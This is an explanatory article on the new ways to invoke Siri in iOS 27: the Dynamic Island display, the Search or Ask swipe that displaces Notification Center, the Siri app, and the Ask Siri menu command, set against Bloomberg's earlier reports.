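# "Ask Siri", "Write with Siri" and Siri in the Dynamic Island: the new ways to reach Siri in iOS 27

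## How people reached Siri before iOS 27, and what Bloomberg reported

Siri is the assistant built into the iPhone and Apple's other devices. It answers or carries out requests that people speak or type. On 24 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Apple was testing new ways to start a request: an "Ask Siri" command in app menus, a "Write with Siri" option on the keyboard, and a display at the top of the screen to replace the glow around its edges. Versions of all three have since shipped. Apple (2026) announced a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June, and in September it released the assistant as an opt-in beta with iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's operating system.

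### Buttons, wake phrases and typing

Siri arrived on the iPhone 4S in October 2011. For the next three years, people usually invoked it by holding down the Home button, the round button below the screen. The iPhone X of 2017 had no Home button, so Apple moved this function to the side button, which also locks the phone. Press reports often call it the power button. Holding the side button still opens Siri in iOS 27.

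The wake phrase "Hey Siri" came with iOS 8 in September 2014. At first the phone listened for it only while charging. The iPhone 6s, released a year later, could listen all the time because it used a low-power chip to do so. With iOS 17, in September 2023, Apple let people drop the "Hey" and say only "Siri", though "Hey Siri" still worked.

Type to Siri began in 2017 as an accessibility setting in iOS 11. Once a user switched it on, holding the button for Siri brought up a keyboard. In October 2024, iOS 18.1 added a gesture for typing to Siri, a double tap at the bottom edge of the screen, on phones that could run Apple's new AI features. Nothing on the screen marks the spot, so the gesture is easy to miss.

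Since 2020, a small coloured orb near the bottom of the screen had shown that Siri was listening. On the newer phones, the same update replaced the orb with a band of shifting coloured light around the edge of the display. About seventeen months later, Bloomberg reported that Apple was preparing to replace this glow.

All these methods open Siri with an empty request. Someone who wants help with a particular email holds the button or says the phrase, then usually has to describe the email.

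### The parts of the iPhone involved

The Dynamic Island is the black pill-shaped area around the front camera on most recent iPhones. It expands to show activity such as a running timer or an incoming call. Apple introduced it in 2022 with the iPhone 14 Pro.

Spotlight, Apple's built-in search, covers apps, files and the web. iPhone users have mostly opened it from the home screen by swiping down in the middle or tapping the small Search button. Notification Center, which lists recent alerts, has opened with a downward swipe from the top of the display since iOS 5 in 2011. iOS 27 moves that gesture to make room for Siri.

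Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of generative AI features, first reached users in October 2024 and requires an iPhone 15 Pro or a later supported model. It includes Writing Tools, a panel with preset buttons for rewriting, proofreading or summarising text. People usually open the panel by selecting text and looking for it in the menu that pops up.

### What Gurman reported on 24 March

Mark Gurman, who wrote the Bloomberg article, covers Apple and is best known for reporting on products before the company announces them. He attributed his account to people with knowledge of the matter, whom he did not name because the plans were private. An Apple spokesperson declined to comment. By then, Apple had said publicly only that its June conference would feature "AI advancements" and, in January, that it was working with Google on the models behind Siri.

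The original article is behind a paywall, as Sellers (2026) noted the same day in *Apple purportedly plans a standalone Siri app for iOS 27*, which quotes the passage on the Dynamic Island word for word. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the article two days later as *Apple plans AI reboot with Siri app* (2026), which is free to read. iClarified's *Apple to Launch Standalone Siri App and Chatbot Experience in iOS 27* (2026) closely paraphrases it. Dozens of headlines followed from this one article, but they rely on the same unnamed sources, so their number adds nothing to the evidence.

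Gurman presented part of the plan as more or less settled. Apple would unveil the new Siri on 8 June at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), the annual event where it previews software. People would be able to converse with Siri by text or voice. It would draw on personal data such as messages, notes and emails, and complete tasks inside apps. The side button and the voice command would remain.

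He also described Apple as "working to" replace Spotlight with Siri, so that one field would both find things on the phone and take broader questions. That wording describes a project under way rather than a final decision. It fit with a September 2025 Bloomberg report. *Apple Planning AI Web Search Tool for Siri to Rival OpenAI* reported that Apple was building a system to answer questions from the web through Siri, and had discussed adding it to Spotlight later.

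The new controls were less certain. Gurman described four things that Apple was testing:

- A separate Siri app for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. It would keep past conversations in a list or a grid, let people pin and search them, and accept documents and photos as attachments. The conversations themselves would look like threads in Apple's Messages app.
- A new display for Siri to take the place of the glowing edges. In one version Siri sat in the Dynamic Island, where it prompted the user to "Search or Ask" and later opened into a larger panel of results. Gurman warned that the final design could change, since Apple's designers usually try several.
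- An "Ask Siri" toggle in the menus of Apple's built-in apps. A person would select something, choose the command, and so send the selection into a new conversation with Siri. Gurman's examples were asking for more information about highlighted text and pulling up related emails, and he compared the toggle to one in ChatGPT's iPhone app.
- A "Write with Siri" option at the top of the keyboard. As he described it, this was a shortcut to a feature that already existed: it would open the Writing Tools menu, which he called difficult to find in the current iOS.

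The article's wording makes it easy to mistake a feature in testing for a confirmed one. Gurman introduced the last two items by writing that Apple was "testing the idea" of new entry points, then wrote in the next sentence that the "Ask Siri" toggle "will appear" across the built-in apps. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Overhaul* described both commands as things Apple might add. iClarified kept the word "tested" but told readers they could highlight text "in any app", where Gurman had written only about Apple's own apps.

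Apple's testing of a standalone Siri app did not settle whether it would release one. According to MacRumors' *A Siri Chatbot is Coming in iOS 27* (2026), published on 21 January, Gurman reported that Apple was testing a chatbot version of Siri as a standalone app but would build it into the operating system instead. iDrop News' *Apple’s AI Pivot* quotes him as writing that the company "doesn't plan to offer that version to customers". In March, he reported that Apple planned to release the app later in the year. MacRumors took this to mean that Apple had changed its plans, while some of the site's readers thought Gurman had been wrong. His reports agree that Apple was testing an app and differ only over whether it meant to release one. Apple did release it, so the January report misjudged the outcome, although it was correct about the test.

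### Why a redesign was due

At WWDC in June 2024, Apple previewed an improved Siri that could use a person's messages and emails, take account of what was on the screen, and do more inside apps. It advertised those abilities when it launched the iPhone 16 that September, but they did not arrive. According to Gurman, Apple first planned to release them in spring 2025, then delayed them to March 2026, and then to later in 2026.

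Bloomberg's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) had reported the last delay on 11 February, citing people familiar with the matter who described trouble in testing. Apple had meant to put the features into iOS 26.4 in March, and was now working to spread them over later versions, possibly as late as iOS 27 in September. (In 2025 Apple jumped from iOS 18 to iOS 26, to match the year ahead.) By the time of the March article, many of the people involved expected most of the promised features to be delayed until the autumn.

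Part of the reason is that Apple rebuilt Siri from the ground up. Mike Rockwell, the executive who had taken charge of Siri, told journalists this after the June announcement, according to Christoffel (2026) in *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*.

Meanwhile, iPhone buyers in the United States had sued Apple, alleging that it deceived them by marketing features that did not yet exist, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Under a settlement agreement dated 5 May 2026, Apple pays $250 million in cash into a fund and gets none of it back, according to the buyers' *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Proposed Settlement* (2026). MacRumors put the most an eligible owner could receive at $95. Apple admitted no liability and denied any wrongdoing, according to Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, one of the buyers' law firms. Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M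 Settlement For Apple’s Misleading AI Claims* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California gave the deal preliminary approval on 17 July, over the objections of some class members who wanted more. Preliminary approval allows notices to go out to everyone the settlement covers, but final approval is a separate decision.

The lawsuit was about what Siri could do, but the delayed abilities also affect how people start a request. An assistant that can discuss a particular email is more useful if the user can give it that email. A conversation also needs space on the screen, which Siri's band of light does not provide.

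Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in 2025 that the company did not want to send people "off into some chat experience" to get things done. Gurman thought the popularity of ChatGPT and similar services had made that position hard to maintain.

### From the report to iOS 27.3

- 19 April 2026: Gurman wrote in his newsletter that invoking Siri would bring up a "Search or Ask" prompt in the Dynamic Island, with a glowing cursor and a thin glow around the island's edges. His account is summarised in MacRumors' *WWDC 2026 Graphic Teases Major iOS 27 Feature* (2026).
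- 12 May: A further Bloomberg report added the gesture, a swipe down from the top centre of the screen in any app, and described a transparent card for results. The details are in MacRumors' *iOS 27 Getting Major Siri Redesign With Chat Interface and Dedicated App* (2026).
- 18 May: Bloomberg returned to the keyboard. Besides the "Write With Siri" toggle, Apple was testing a "Help Me Write" option that came up when someone invoked Siri with a text field open, according to MacRumors' *Apple Expanding AI Writing Tools With Grammar Checker in iOS 27* (2026).
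- 28 May: Bloomberg published pictures of the new interface, in Bloomberg's *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026). They were its own illustrations, drawn from information it had viewed and from unnamed sources, and not leaked screenshots.
- 8 June: Apple announced Siri AI at WWDC and opened it to developers for testing the same day.
- 14 September: Apple released iOS 27 to the public, the subject of AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026).
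- 26 October: Apple released iOS 27.2 with more tools for Siri AI, as reported by Washenko (2026), in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*. Most people went to it straight from 27.0, because Apple issued iOS 27.1 only for the launch of one new model, the iPhone Duo, a gap explained in mobiFlip's *iOS 27.3* (2026).
- 3 November: The first beta of iOS 27.3 let developers begin connecting their own apps to Siri AI, according to Hardy (2026), in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta*. A second beta followed on 16 November and a third on 30 November.
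- 7 December: Apple gave developers the release candidate of iOS 27.3, the build that becomes the public version if no further bugs turn up, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple Seeds iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates* (2026). On that date iOS 27.3 had still not gone out to the public. The release was due later in December, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026).

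## What Siri shows in the Dynamic Island

On iPhones with a Dynamic Island, Siri AI opens there instead of lighting up the edges of the screen. Its answer also appears there, and swiping down on the answer starts a conversation. Bloomberg described most of this before Apple announced it, but some details changed and others remain unconfirmed.

### A weather request, step by step

Suppose someone wants to know whether it will rain.

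1. They say "Siri" or "Hey Siri", or hold down the side button, and ask. The phone needs an internet connection, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*.
2. A swirling, glowing orb expands out of the Dynamic Island. On the iPhone it has the shape of a pill, which hides the cutouts in the display beneath it, according to MacRumors' *Siri Uses Pill Shape to Hide the Dynamic Island in iOS 27* (2026).
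3. An animation plays while Siri works on the question.
4. The orb expands into a short answer. For the weather, this is a card with the current forecast. A question about appointments brings up a list in the style of the Calendar app, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*.
5. Swiping down on the answer opens a text bar, where the user can ask about the weekend or correct a misunderstanding. A "+" button adds images or documents.
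6. Tapping a pair of outward-facing arrows in the upper right corner opens the conversation in the Siri app.

Someone who only wants the forecast can stop at the fourth step.

Siri speaks its answer when the user activates it by voice. It also speaks when the user presses the side button, unless the phone is in Silent mode, in which case it only shows the card. Users can change this behaviour.

The first step comes from Apple's guide to the released software. The others are based mostly on accounts of the June and July test versions, so small details may have changed before September. *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (MacRumors, 2026), for instance, describes a glassy, brightly coloured bubble, with answers in the same area. The arrows come from *Start Typing to Siri Right from Your Home Screen* (Intriago, 2026), which used a typed question, not a spoken one, in the July public beta. In that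 version, a grey bar at the bottom of the answer marked where to swipe, and the expanded window had a microphone button for spoken follow-ups. Apple promised in June that people could extend "almost any response" into a conversation, so there may be exceptions.

### How the reported designs compare with iOS 27

In the version Gurman described in March, a glowing icon and a "Searching" label appeared in the Dynamic Island while Siri worked. According to MacRumors' summary of the report, results appeared in a translucent panel, and pulling it down began a conversation.

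In April, Gurman wrote that Apple's WWDC artwork, a glowing number 26 on a black background, hinted at the "Search or Ask" prompt and its glowing cursor. He said they were part of a design that was "currently being tested" (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2026). MacRumors' *Apple Teases Major iOS 27 Feature* (2026) adds that the thin glow around the Island would also surround the search bar in the Siri app.

By 12 May, the reported design was closer to the finished product. MacRumors reported that the voice command and the side button would bring up a pill-shaped animation, while the new swipe would bring up the "Search or Ask" bar. Bloomberg's illustrations at the end of the month also showed Siri in the Island, though Gurman warned that the final version could differ, according to Engadget's *Here's what Apple's Siri overhaul for iOS 27 could look like*.

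| Reported detail | When | In iOS 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Siri appears in the Dynamic Island | March | Shipped |
| Glowing icon while Siri works | March | Changed to a glowing, pill-shaped orb |
| "Searching" label | March | Unconfirmed |
| Larger panel or card with results | March, May | Shipped |
| Pulling down the answer to start a conversation | March, May | Shipped |
| "Search or Ask" prompt whenever Siri opens | April | Changed: the prompt comes with the swipe |
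| Glowing cursor and thin glow around the Island | April | Unconfirmed |
| Small cards for weather and appointments | May | Shipped |

The artwork was weak evidence for any particular design, because a glowing number could have fitted many interfaces. The hint was loosely right, since Siri AI does glow, but the useful information in the April report came from Gurman's sources.

His description of Siri as an "always-on agent" living in the Island, quoted in BGR's *This Is What Apple's Upgraded iOS 27 Siri Might Actually Look Like*, could also mislead. In the June hands-on, the bubble appeared when someone activated Siri and did not stay at the top of the screen permanently.

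### What changes without the glow

People could notice the old glow wherever they were looking, but it didn't show where the answer would appear. Siri AI puts both the animation and the answer at the top of the screen, so someone typing near the bottom has to look up, but only to one place.

The app underneath remains partly visible, as it did before. By the iOS 15 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, Siri had stopped taking over the whole screen, and Siri and its response appeared on top of the current app so that people could refer to what was there. The glow covered very little. With Siri AI, the pill takes up a small area around the camera, the answer card takes up more, and opening the conversation enlarges the window further.

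An app that stays visible while Siri is open isn't necessarily usable. Before the June announcement, Gadget Hacks argued that opening the old Siri effectively paused whatever the user was doing. It also cited a report that longer tasks would continue in the Island while people kept using their phones. That would help more than a smaller animation, but whether it shipped is unconfirmed.

Both designs use movement to show that Siri is active, but it is less clear whether Siri AI looks different when it is listening and when it is working. Mohammed's *iOS 27 Leak Shows More Siri AI Animations Apple Didn't Demo* reports that in June 9to5Mac found separate animations for the two states in the files of the iOS 27 beta. Both used a three-dimensional version of the Apple Intelligence logo, which turned from side to side for listening and rotated to the right for thinking. Apple had not demonstrated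 either one. Some people who saw the files suggested that the orb had already replaced the logo, or that Apple meant the animations for its writing tools. Unused files often remain in test software, so finding the animations there does not show that Siri AI uses them.

MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, based on a month with the beta, called the interface a "black box". ChatGPT and Gemini show when they are spending longer on a question, but the reviewer found in July that Siri AI did not. In the reviewer's experience, longer requests also seemed to fail more often, with a generic message that something had gone wrong. A user watching the animation therefore could not tell a slow answer from one that was about to fail. Someone who asks mainly about the weather may never notice the missing indicator.

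Opinions on the look are even weaker evidence, because they are first reactions from enthusiasts a few days after the announcement. Under MacRumors' article on the pill shape, the reader whose comment got the most votes (15) preferred the "rainbow edge glow" and found the bubble less friendly. Another reader also preferred the glow.

### Finding an answer again

A more practical change comes after the answer closes. In May 2026, Bruce complained on the AppleVis forum that answers vanished as soon as Siri stopped talking (*How do I stop SIRI's answers from disappearing from my iPhone screen*). Another user had the same problem on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. A third user sometimes wanted answers to disappear because they could cover part of the app in use.

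The Siri app eases that conflict, because an answer no longer has to stay on the screen to remain available. The app saves conversations so that people can revisit or continue them, according to the list of new features in Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. Conversations also sync through iCloud, so one started on an iPhone can continue on a Mac.

On a trip to the Italian town of Gaeta, the MacStories reviewer photographed a ship with the Camera app's Siri mode, learned that it was a naval training vessel, and asked follow-up questions in the panel floating over the screen. The reviewer later found the conversation in the Siri app and asked more about the ship's history.

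The list, grid and search that Gurman described in March shipped in the app. Pressing and holding a conversation lets users pin, rename or delete it, according to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*. The Keep Conversations setting stores conversations for 30 days, one year or forever, and forever is the default. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* criticises that default and describes unease at finding late-night questions and rough drafts stored in order.

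Engadget found that the Siri app's history leaves out some short commands, such as setting a timer or playing a song, although Intriago (2026) wrote in *Siri App* that the app keeps a record of any request. These commands need no record because the timer or the song is the result. Engadget's examples do not show whether the app saves a quick weather question, which falls between a command and a conversation.

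Reviewers also found faults in the July beta. On MacStories' test devices, the app stuttered while scrolling, typed letters were slow to appear, and some panels meant to list an answer's sources were empty. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* describes trying to upload the same picture to Siri several times because no thumbnail or confirmation appeared. Apple had two more months to fix such problems before the public release.

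### Devices without a Dynamic Island

A MacRumors reader whose iPhone 16e has no Dynamic Island asked under the May report, "Where will Siri live?!" The iPhone 16e and 17e can run Siri AI, but they have a notch, a black cutout at the top of the screen that cannot expand.

The voice command and the side button do not depend on the Dynamic Island, and Apple's guide lists the side button for every iPhone with Face ID. In *iOS 27 Added One Gesture to the Dynamic Island*, Jain tried the swipe on both phones with the first developer beta. It did not work on either, though Jain thought Apple might extend it to them later. Apple's guide to the released version still describes the gesture as a use of the Dynamic Island. The animation Siri AI shows on these two phones is unconfirmed.

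The standard iPhone 15 can also cause confusion because it has a Dynamic Island but cannot run Siri AI, which the new display requires.

Apple built Siri AI into Spotlight on the iPad and Mac. A Mac user presses Command and the space bar, types a question in the search field and can continue the conversation from there. On both devices, Siri first appears as an orb. On Vision Pro, Apple's headset, Siri is a three-dimensional object that the wearer can place anywhere in the room. The wearer can start a request by looking at it and speaking.

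In the 9to5Mac article *Siri AI hints at new iPhone 18 Pro design change*, Christoffel (2026) took Siri's pill shape as a sign that Apple had designed it for a narrower Dynamic Island. Christoffel predicted that buyers of the new phone would see Siri "as it was intended", as a circle. One leaker put the new cutout at about 13.5 mm wide, down from 20.7 mm on the iPhone 17 Pro. The iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple (2026) announced on 9 September, does have a smaller Dynamic Island. Apple did not mention a round Siri in the announcement, so only the prediction about the Island's size has been confirmed.

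### Timers, calls and other activities

Siri now shares the Dynamic Island with calls and Live Activities, the small displays that apps update while something is in progress, such as a countdown or a delivery. The Dynamic Island on the iPhone 18 Pro can show three Live Activities at once.

Apple did not explain in its June or September announcement what happens to these displays when Siri opens. Siri's pill spans the full width of the Island, so it presumably covers them or pushes them aside until it closes. A timer keeps running, but someone watching its countdown may lose sight of it when they ask Siri a question. The larger answer card leaves even less room.

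A developer reported a related failure on Apple's developer site, in *Activity.request from Siri-triggered LiveActivityIntent fails with ActivityAuthorization visibility*. The developer's app, Timely, shows countdowns as Live Activities. Siri could start one countdown, but a request for a second failed while the first was running, and Siri replied that something had gone wrong. The same action worked from Shortcuts, Apple's app for automating tasks. The error occurred when the app asked the system to start the new activity, and it concerned the app's "visibility", which suggests the cause was a rule about when apps may start Live Activities rather than a lack of room in the Island.

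## The swipe from the top of the screen and the move of Notification Center

The voice command and the side button both start Siri for a spoken request. The new gesture, a swipe down from the top centre of the screen, opens Search or Ask, a text field for searching the phone and asking Siri. The gesture works in any app. iPhone owners have used the same swipe to see their notifications since 2011, so anyone who turns on Siri AI has to open Notification Center from the top left corner instead.

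### Using Search or Ask

Someone reading a web page can swipe down from the Dynamic Island to open the field over the page, then type part of a file's name to find it. They can also type or speak a question to Siri, according to MacRumors.

Apple's instructions are somewhat imprecise about where to swipe. The iPhone User Guide says to swipe down "from the top of the screen" but doesn't mention that the swipe must start near the middle of the top edge. Apple's support page *Use Siri on your Apple devices* says to swipe down "from the center of the screen". That works on the Home Screen, where Intriago opened the field this way in the public beta. Inside an app, a swipe from the center of the screen usually scrolls the page, so the swipe has to start at the top edge.

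Before iOS 27, anyone using an app had to leave it to search the phone. Jain, who tried the first developer beta on an iPhone Air, could use the swipe to look for another app while browsing YouTube, or do a sum while checking a bank balance. Within a week, it had become one of Jain's most-used features.

The swipe also changes how people type to Siri. Apple's support page lists the double tap at the bottom edge only for the older Siri, where users must first turn on Type to Siri. With Siri AI, typing is always available, and the page lists the swipe first among the ways to type.

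### Search results or an answer from Siri

Apple explains the choice between searching and asking Siri most clearly for the Mac. According to Apple's *Find what you need with Spotlight on Mac*, results appear as soon as someone starts typing, with the best match at the top. To ask Siri something, they type the question and press Return. Answers to sums and conversions, such as "15% of 85", appear in the field itself without pressing Return.

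But Return also opens a search result, and the guide does not explain what happens when the same words could be a search or a question. Someone who types "lease" probably wants a document, while someone who types "when does my lease end" probably wants Siri to read it. The Mac could easily choose the wrong action for less clear-cut queries.

For the iPhone, Apple's support page only tells people to type their request in the field. In Intriago's instructions for starting a conversation, users also tap either a blue arrow or "Show Results" after typing. This suggests that the iPhone works like the Mac, showing matches first and Siri's answer once the user submits the text. How the iPhone handles an ambiguous phrase is unconfirmed.

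Searching and asking overlap, because Siri can run a search of its own. MacRumors explains that the software coordinating Siri's work can draw on the Spotlight index, which holds data from apps such as Mail, Calendar and Messages. An ordinary search term can also return something closer to an answer. When Engadget's reviewer typed "Black Clover", the title of an anime series, the phone showed the episode the reviewer had most recently watched on the streaming service Crunchyroll.

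### What became of Spotlight

On the iPhone, Search or Ask replaces Spotlight's interface but still uses its index. In May, heise's *iOS 27 Leaks and Renderings* described a test version that kept familiar parts of Spotlight, including app suggestions. The swipe and the field are the same on the iPad.

Mac users give up much less than iPhone users do, since the same keyboard shortcut still opens Spotlight. The Spotlight name also remains, although MacRumors' *macOS 27 Golden Gate Hands-On* (2026) calls the new field on the Mac Search or Ask too. The Spotlight bar expands to hold a conversation with Siri, and users can move and resize it, according to MacStories.

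Apple also rebuilt the search itself. Its June announcement listed more stable and efficient search in Spotlight, Photos and Mail among the general improvements (Apple, 2026). Some of what people like about the new field may therefore come from better search rather than Siri.

A Digital Trends writer favors the merger because most questions that used to lead to a list of links in Safari now get a short answer immediately. But a reader commenting under MacRumors' guide in June went back to searching from Safari's address bar because the new Siri "doesn't search online". Siri AI can search the web, so this may have been a fault in the beta.

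A new user may also try the field before Siri AI has finished indexing everything on the phone, which Engadget warns can take several days after the upgrade. Apple suggests leaving the phone plugged in for longer to speed this up. People can exclude apps they don't want it to search. In July the reviewer also found that Siri could retrieve delivery messages from Apple's Mail app but not from Gmail, and that it failed when asked where to find particular phone settings.

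### The top edge before and after

Control Center, the panel for quick settings such as brightness and Wi-Fi, stays where it was. Only the middle of the edge changes.

| Swipe down from | Siri AI off | Siri AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Top left corner | Notification Center | Notification Center |
| Top centre | Notification Center | Search or Ask |
| Top right corner | Control Center | Control Center |

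Funaki (2026) describes the layout in *iOS27.2で上からスワイプするとSiri AIが出る、通知センターを開く方法*, a Japanese guide to opening Notification Center. Funaki checked the layout on an iPhone 17 running iOS 27.2.

The left corner already opened Notification Center before iOS 27, as the first row shows. Smith (2026), in *If Your iPhone's Notification Swipe Stopped Working, Here's Why*, points out that some people may have learned to swipe from the corners on the iPhone X because its notch was in the middle of the top edge. These people will hardly notice the change.

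New alerts also arrive differently. Three days before Apple's announcement, Gurman reported that they would slide in from the left, "aligning with the new gesture system", as quoted by Stuff. PhoneArena described the same animation in the beta and thought it might guide people to the new spot. According to Apple's guide, people have long opened older notifications on the Lock Screen by swiping up from the middle, so the conflict with Siri occurs mainly when the phone is unlocked.

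### Moved, and only for people who turn on Siri AI

Notification Center opens as it always has until someone enables Siri AI. Hall (2026) made this clear two days after the announcement in *iOS 27 just broke 15 years of muscle memory*, despite the headline. Cult of Mac's *iOS 27 just broke your oldest iPhone habit* also made this clear.

Other articles got this wrong, including one in Stuff that said before the announcement that the current swipe would no longer be available. The mistake was easy to make because Apple had not yet shown that Siri AI would be optional. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Notifications Will Slide in From Left Side* (2026) covered the same Bloomberg report more carefully, noting that the change might affect only the iPhone 15 Pro and newer models.

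*iOS 27 Just Broke 15 Years of iPhone Muscle Memory* (Park, 2026) wrongly says that Apple removed Notification Center as a separate swipe-down feature and folded notifications into Siri. The error is less excusable because the article came out on 17 June, when the beta was already available. Swiping down from the top-left corner still opens the list of alerts, and people who never enable Siri AI can open it exactly as before.

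In Japan, the change seemed to arrive with a later update. Siri AI gained Japanese in iOS 27.2, at the end of October, and many people there could first turn it on just after installing that version. Funaki's guide describes the smaller notification area as a problem in iOS 27.2, but it also shows that going back to the older Siri restores the old layout.

The Siri swipe failed on the iPhone 16e and 17e in Jain's test, so swiping down from the top centre of those phones presumably still opens notifications, even with Siri AI on, unless Apple has since extended the Siri gesture to them.

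### How the gesture changed during testing

Hall found that swiping down from most of the top edge opened Siri in the first beta, leaving very little room for Notification Center. On the iPad, the Siri area covered nearly all the space above the Home Screen icons, according to 钟 (2026), in *打破 15 年肌肉记忆*, a Chinese summary of Hall's report. Hiding the date or the AM/PM marker, which the iPad shows beside the clock, made the notification area even smaller, apparently because its width depended on how much text was there. Few people would expect a clock setting to affect how they open their notifications.

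Apple evened out the areas in the second beta, giving Notification Center and Control Center roughly equal space on either side of Siri. On the iPad, PhoneArena put each at about two columns of app icons. That leaves a comfortable target at each end of an iPad's screen, but all three areas have to fit across a much narrower screen on an iPhone.

PhoneArena and Cult of Mac thought Apple might adjust the layout again before the autumn, but the basic arrangement stayed. After the release, Hall (2026) wrote in *iOS 27 breaks 15 years of muscle memory on iPhone and iPad* that the swipe opened Siri along "a lot of" the top edge, whereas the wording in the June article was "most of" it.

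### What people complained about

The first and longest-lasting complaint has been about habit. Hall raised it in June and was "still adjusting" on 1 October, after a summer of betas. In July, Engadget's reviewer found the top edge "a bit cramped" with three different swipes along it, and hoped that muscle memory would eventually help.

Complaints began after Siri AI reached more people. On 28 October, two days after the release of iOS 27.2, Funaki reported that a growing number of users found Notification Center harder to open or started Siri by accident. Both problems probably come from the same mistake, in which a user trying to see their notifications starts the swipe too close to the middle and has to close Siri and try again.

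The third complaint is about reach. *用户15年的操作习惯被苹果强行改变*, published on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 on 25 November 2026, argues that the top left corner is hard to reach for people who hold the phone in their right hand, especially on a large model such as a Pro Max. They may need to shift their grip to check an alert. The article offers no measurements, but that corner is the farthest point on the screen from a right thumb. For people who hold the phone in their left hand, the new position is closer than the old one.

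People can relearn a gesture. The usual precedent is the iPhone X, on which Apple moved Control Center from the bottom of the screen to the top right corner, and PhoneArena recalls that getting used to the change took a few months. But practice doesn't solve the problem of reach, so a right-handed owner of a large phone may still find Notification Center's new corner awkward next year.

The number of people who dislike the change is unknown. Eight of the 13 votes in PhoneArena's poll favored the old gesture, but 13 votes are far too few to represent iPhone owners. Funaki did not count the complaints, and the Chinese article relies partly on another outlet's view. The complaints do show that the problem continued after the first weeks of testing.

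### Why Siri is at the top

Apple has not explained the choice, as Smith noted on 5 December. Smith guesses that Apple, which shipped its new assistant two years late and behind Google's, wanted to give it the most prominent place it could. 凤凰网 similarly infers that Apple hopes people will use Siri more if it is easier to open. Both explanations are plausible, but they describe a benefit to Apple and give iPhone owners no reason to give up a familiar swipe.

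The swipe's biggest advantage is that it lets people use Siri silently from anywhere on the phone. Intriago recommends typing to Siri when speaking aloud isn't possible, such as in a meeting or on a train. The voice command requires speech, the side button starts with it, and typing in the Siri app means leaving the current app. With the swipe, people can type while the current app stays on the screen, so Siri can use what is there. While a song was playing, Jain asked when it had come out, without naming it, and got the date.

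Apple could have offered much the same thing through the double tap at the bottom edge, which already opened a keyboard and was within easy reach of either thumb. But that gesture was easy to miss, whereas the Dynamic Island gives people a visible place to start. PhoneArena notes that on Android phones, pulling down from the top still opens notifications, and Google's assistant Gemini has its own trigger.

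The comparison with the iPhone X is also less favourable to Apple than it seems. In 2017 Apple replaced the Home button with a swipe up from the bottom of the screen, so Control Center had to move. This time Apple was not replacing a button. People could already reach Siri in two ways, and Apple chose to put a third where they were used to finding Notification Center.

The new swipe is probably an improvement for someone who types to Siri several times a day, but it adds little for someone who mostly asks for timers by voice. It also makes it harder for that person to open Notification Center, which they do more often than type to Siri.

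### No separate switch, but some workarounds

That second group would benefit from a setting that left Siri AI on but let a swipe from the top centre open Notification Center again. Funaki found no way to customise the swipe in iOS 27.2. 凤凰网 reported on 25 November that there was still no separate switch for the gesture. It quoted a technology site whose writer, after months of use, would turn the gesture off without hesitation. It is unconfirmed whether the release candidate of iOS 27.3 adds a switch.

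Besides practising the new swipe, people have three options, all of which Funaki describes:

- Return to Siri Classic. This brings back the old layout but gives up Siri AI altogether, which is a high price for one gesture.
- Use Back Tap, an accessibility setting that responds to taps on the back of the phone. In Settings, the user opens Accessibility, then Touch, then Back Tap, and assigns Notification Center to a double tap.
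- Use AssistiveTouch, which puts a round button on the screen. It is in the same Touch menu, and the user sets a single tap of the button to open Notification Center.

Funaki suggests AssistiveTouch for people who don't mind a permanent button on the screen and Back Tap for those who do. Neither requires reaching the top of the phone with a thumb.

### The iOS 28 rumour

Apple may change notifications again in 2027. On 25 November, MacRumors (2026) reported hearing from multiple sources that iOS 28 would include significant changes to Notification Center. It gave no details and stressed that this was only a rumour. AppleInsider's *iOS 28 will either fix notification abuse or make it all worse* (2026), published a day later, added no details.

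Neither article connects the plan to the swipe. MacRumors mentioned the plan after a story about apps that send advertisements as notifications, which is a separate complaint. Apple could reconsider where Notification Center opens as part of a redesign, but someone who dislikes opening it from the corner today has no good reason to expect iOS 28 to move it back.

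## The "Ask Siri" command inside apps

With the Ask Siri command, the user starts from a photo, a file or some text and then asks about it. The swipe, the side button and the voice command open Siri first, so the user has to explain what the question is about. In March, Gurman reported that Apple was testing a toggle for this in the menus of its built-in apps. MacRumors called it an "Ask Siri Button" in its headline.

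Apple shipped Ask Siri as a menu command. On an iPhone with Siri AI, people touch and hold something on the screen, such as a file or photo, and choose Ask Siri from the menu, according to Apple's user guide. On a Mac, they control-click an image, a file or some text.

The Ask Siri command has no permanent button in apps and appears only when the user opens the menu. Nothing on a photo shows that holding it opens a menu. People who already hold photos to copy or share them will probably find the command by chance. The Writing Tools menu has much the same problem.

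His description of a toggle inside menus was accurate, but the word "button" was misleading. Apple announced the command for menus across the system, so it also works outside Apple's own apps. People can select text or images in any app and ask about them, according to MacRumors' guide *Siri*, so iClarified's loose phrase "in any app" was close to the finished feature.

### Asking about a picture on a web page

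Suppose someone reading a travel article in Safari, Apple's web browser, sees an uncaptioned photo of a lighthouse and wants to know where the lighthouse is.

1. They touch and hold the photo until a menu appears.
2. They choose Ask Siri.
3. They ask, "Where is this?"
4. Siri answers, and they swipe down to ask something else, such as whether the lighthouse is open to visitors.
5. They tap "+" to add a second photo and ask whether both pictures show the same place.

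Apple's guide covers the first three steps. The last two come from MacRumors' general description of how Siri answers, so a conversation started from a menu may look slightly different.

Siri receives the photo along with the question, so the user doesn't have to describe the lighthouse. It is unconfirmed whether Siri also receives the page's address or the text around the photo. That context could determine whether the answer is right, because many white lighthouses look alike and the town's name may appear in the article.

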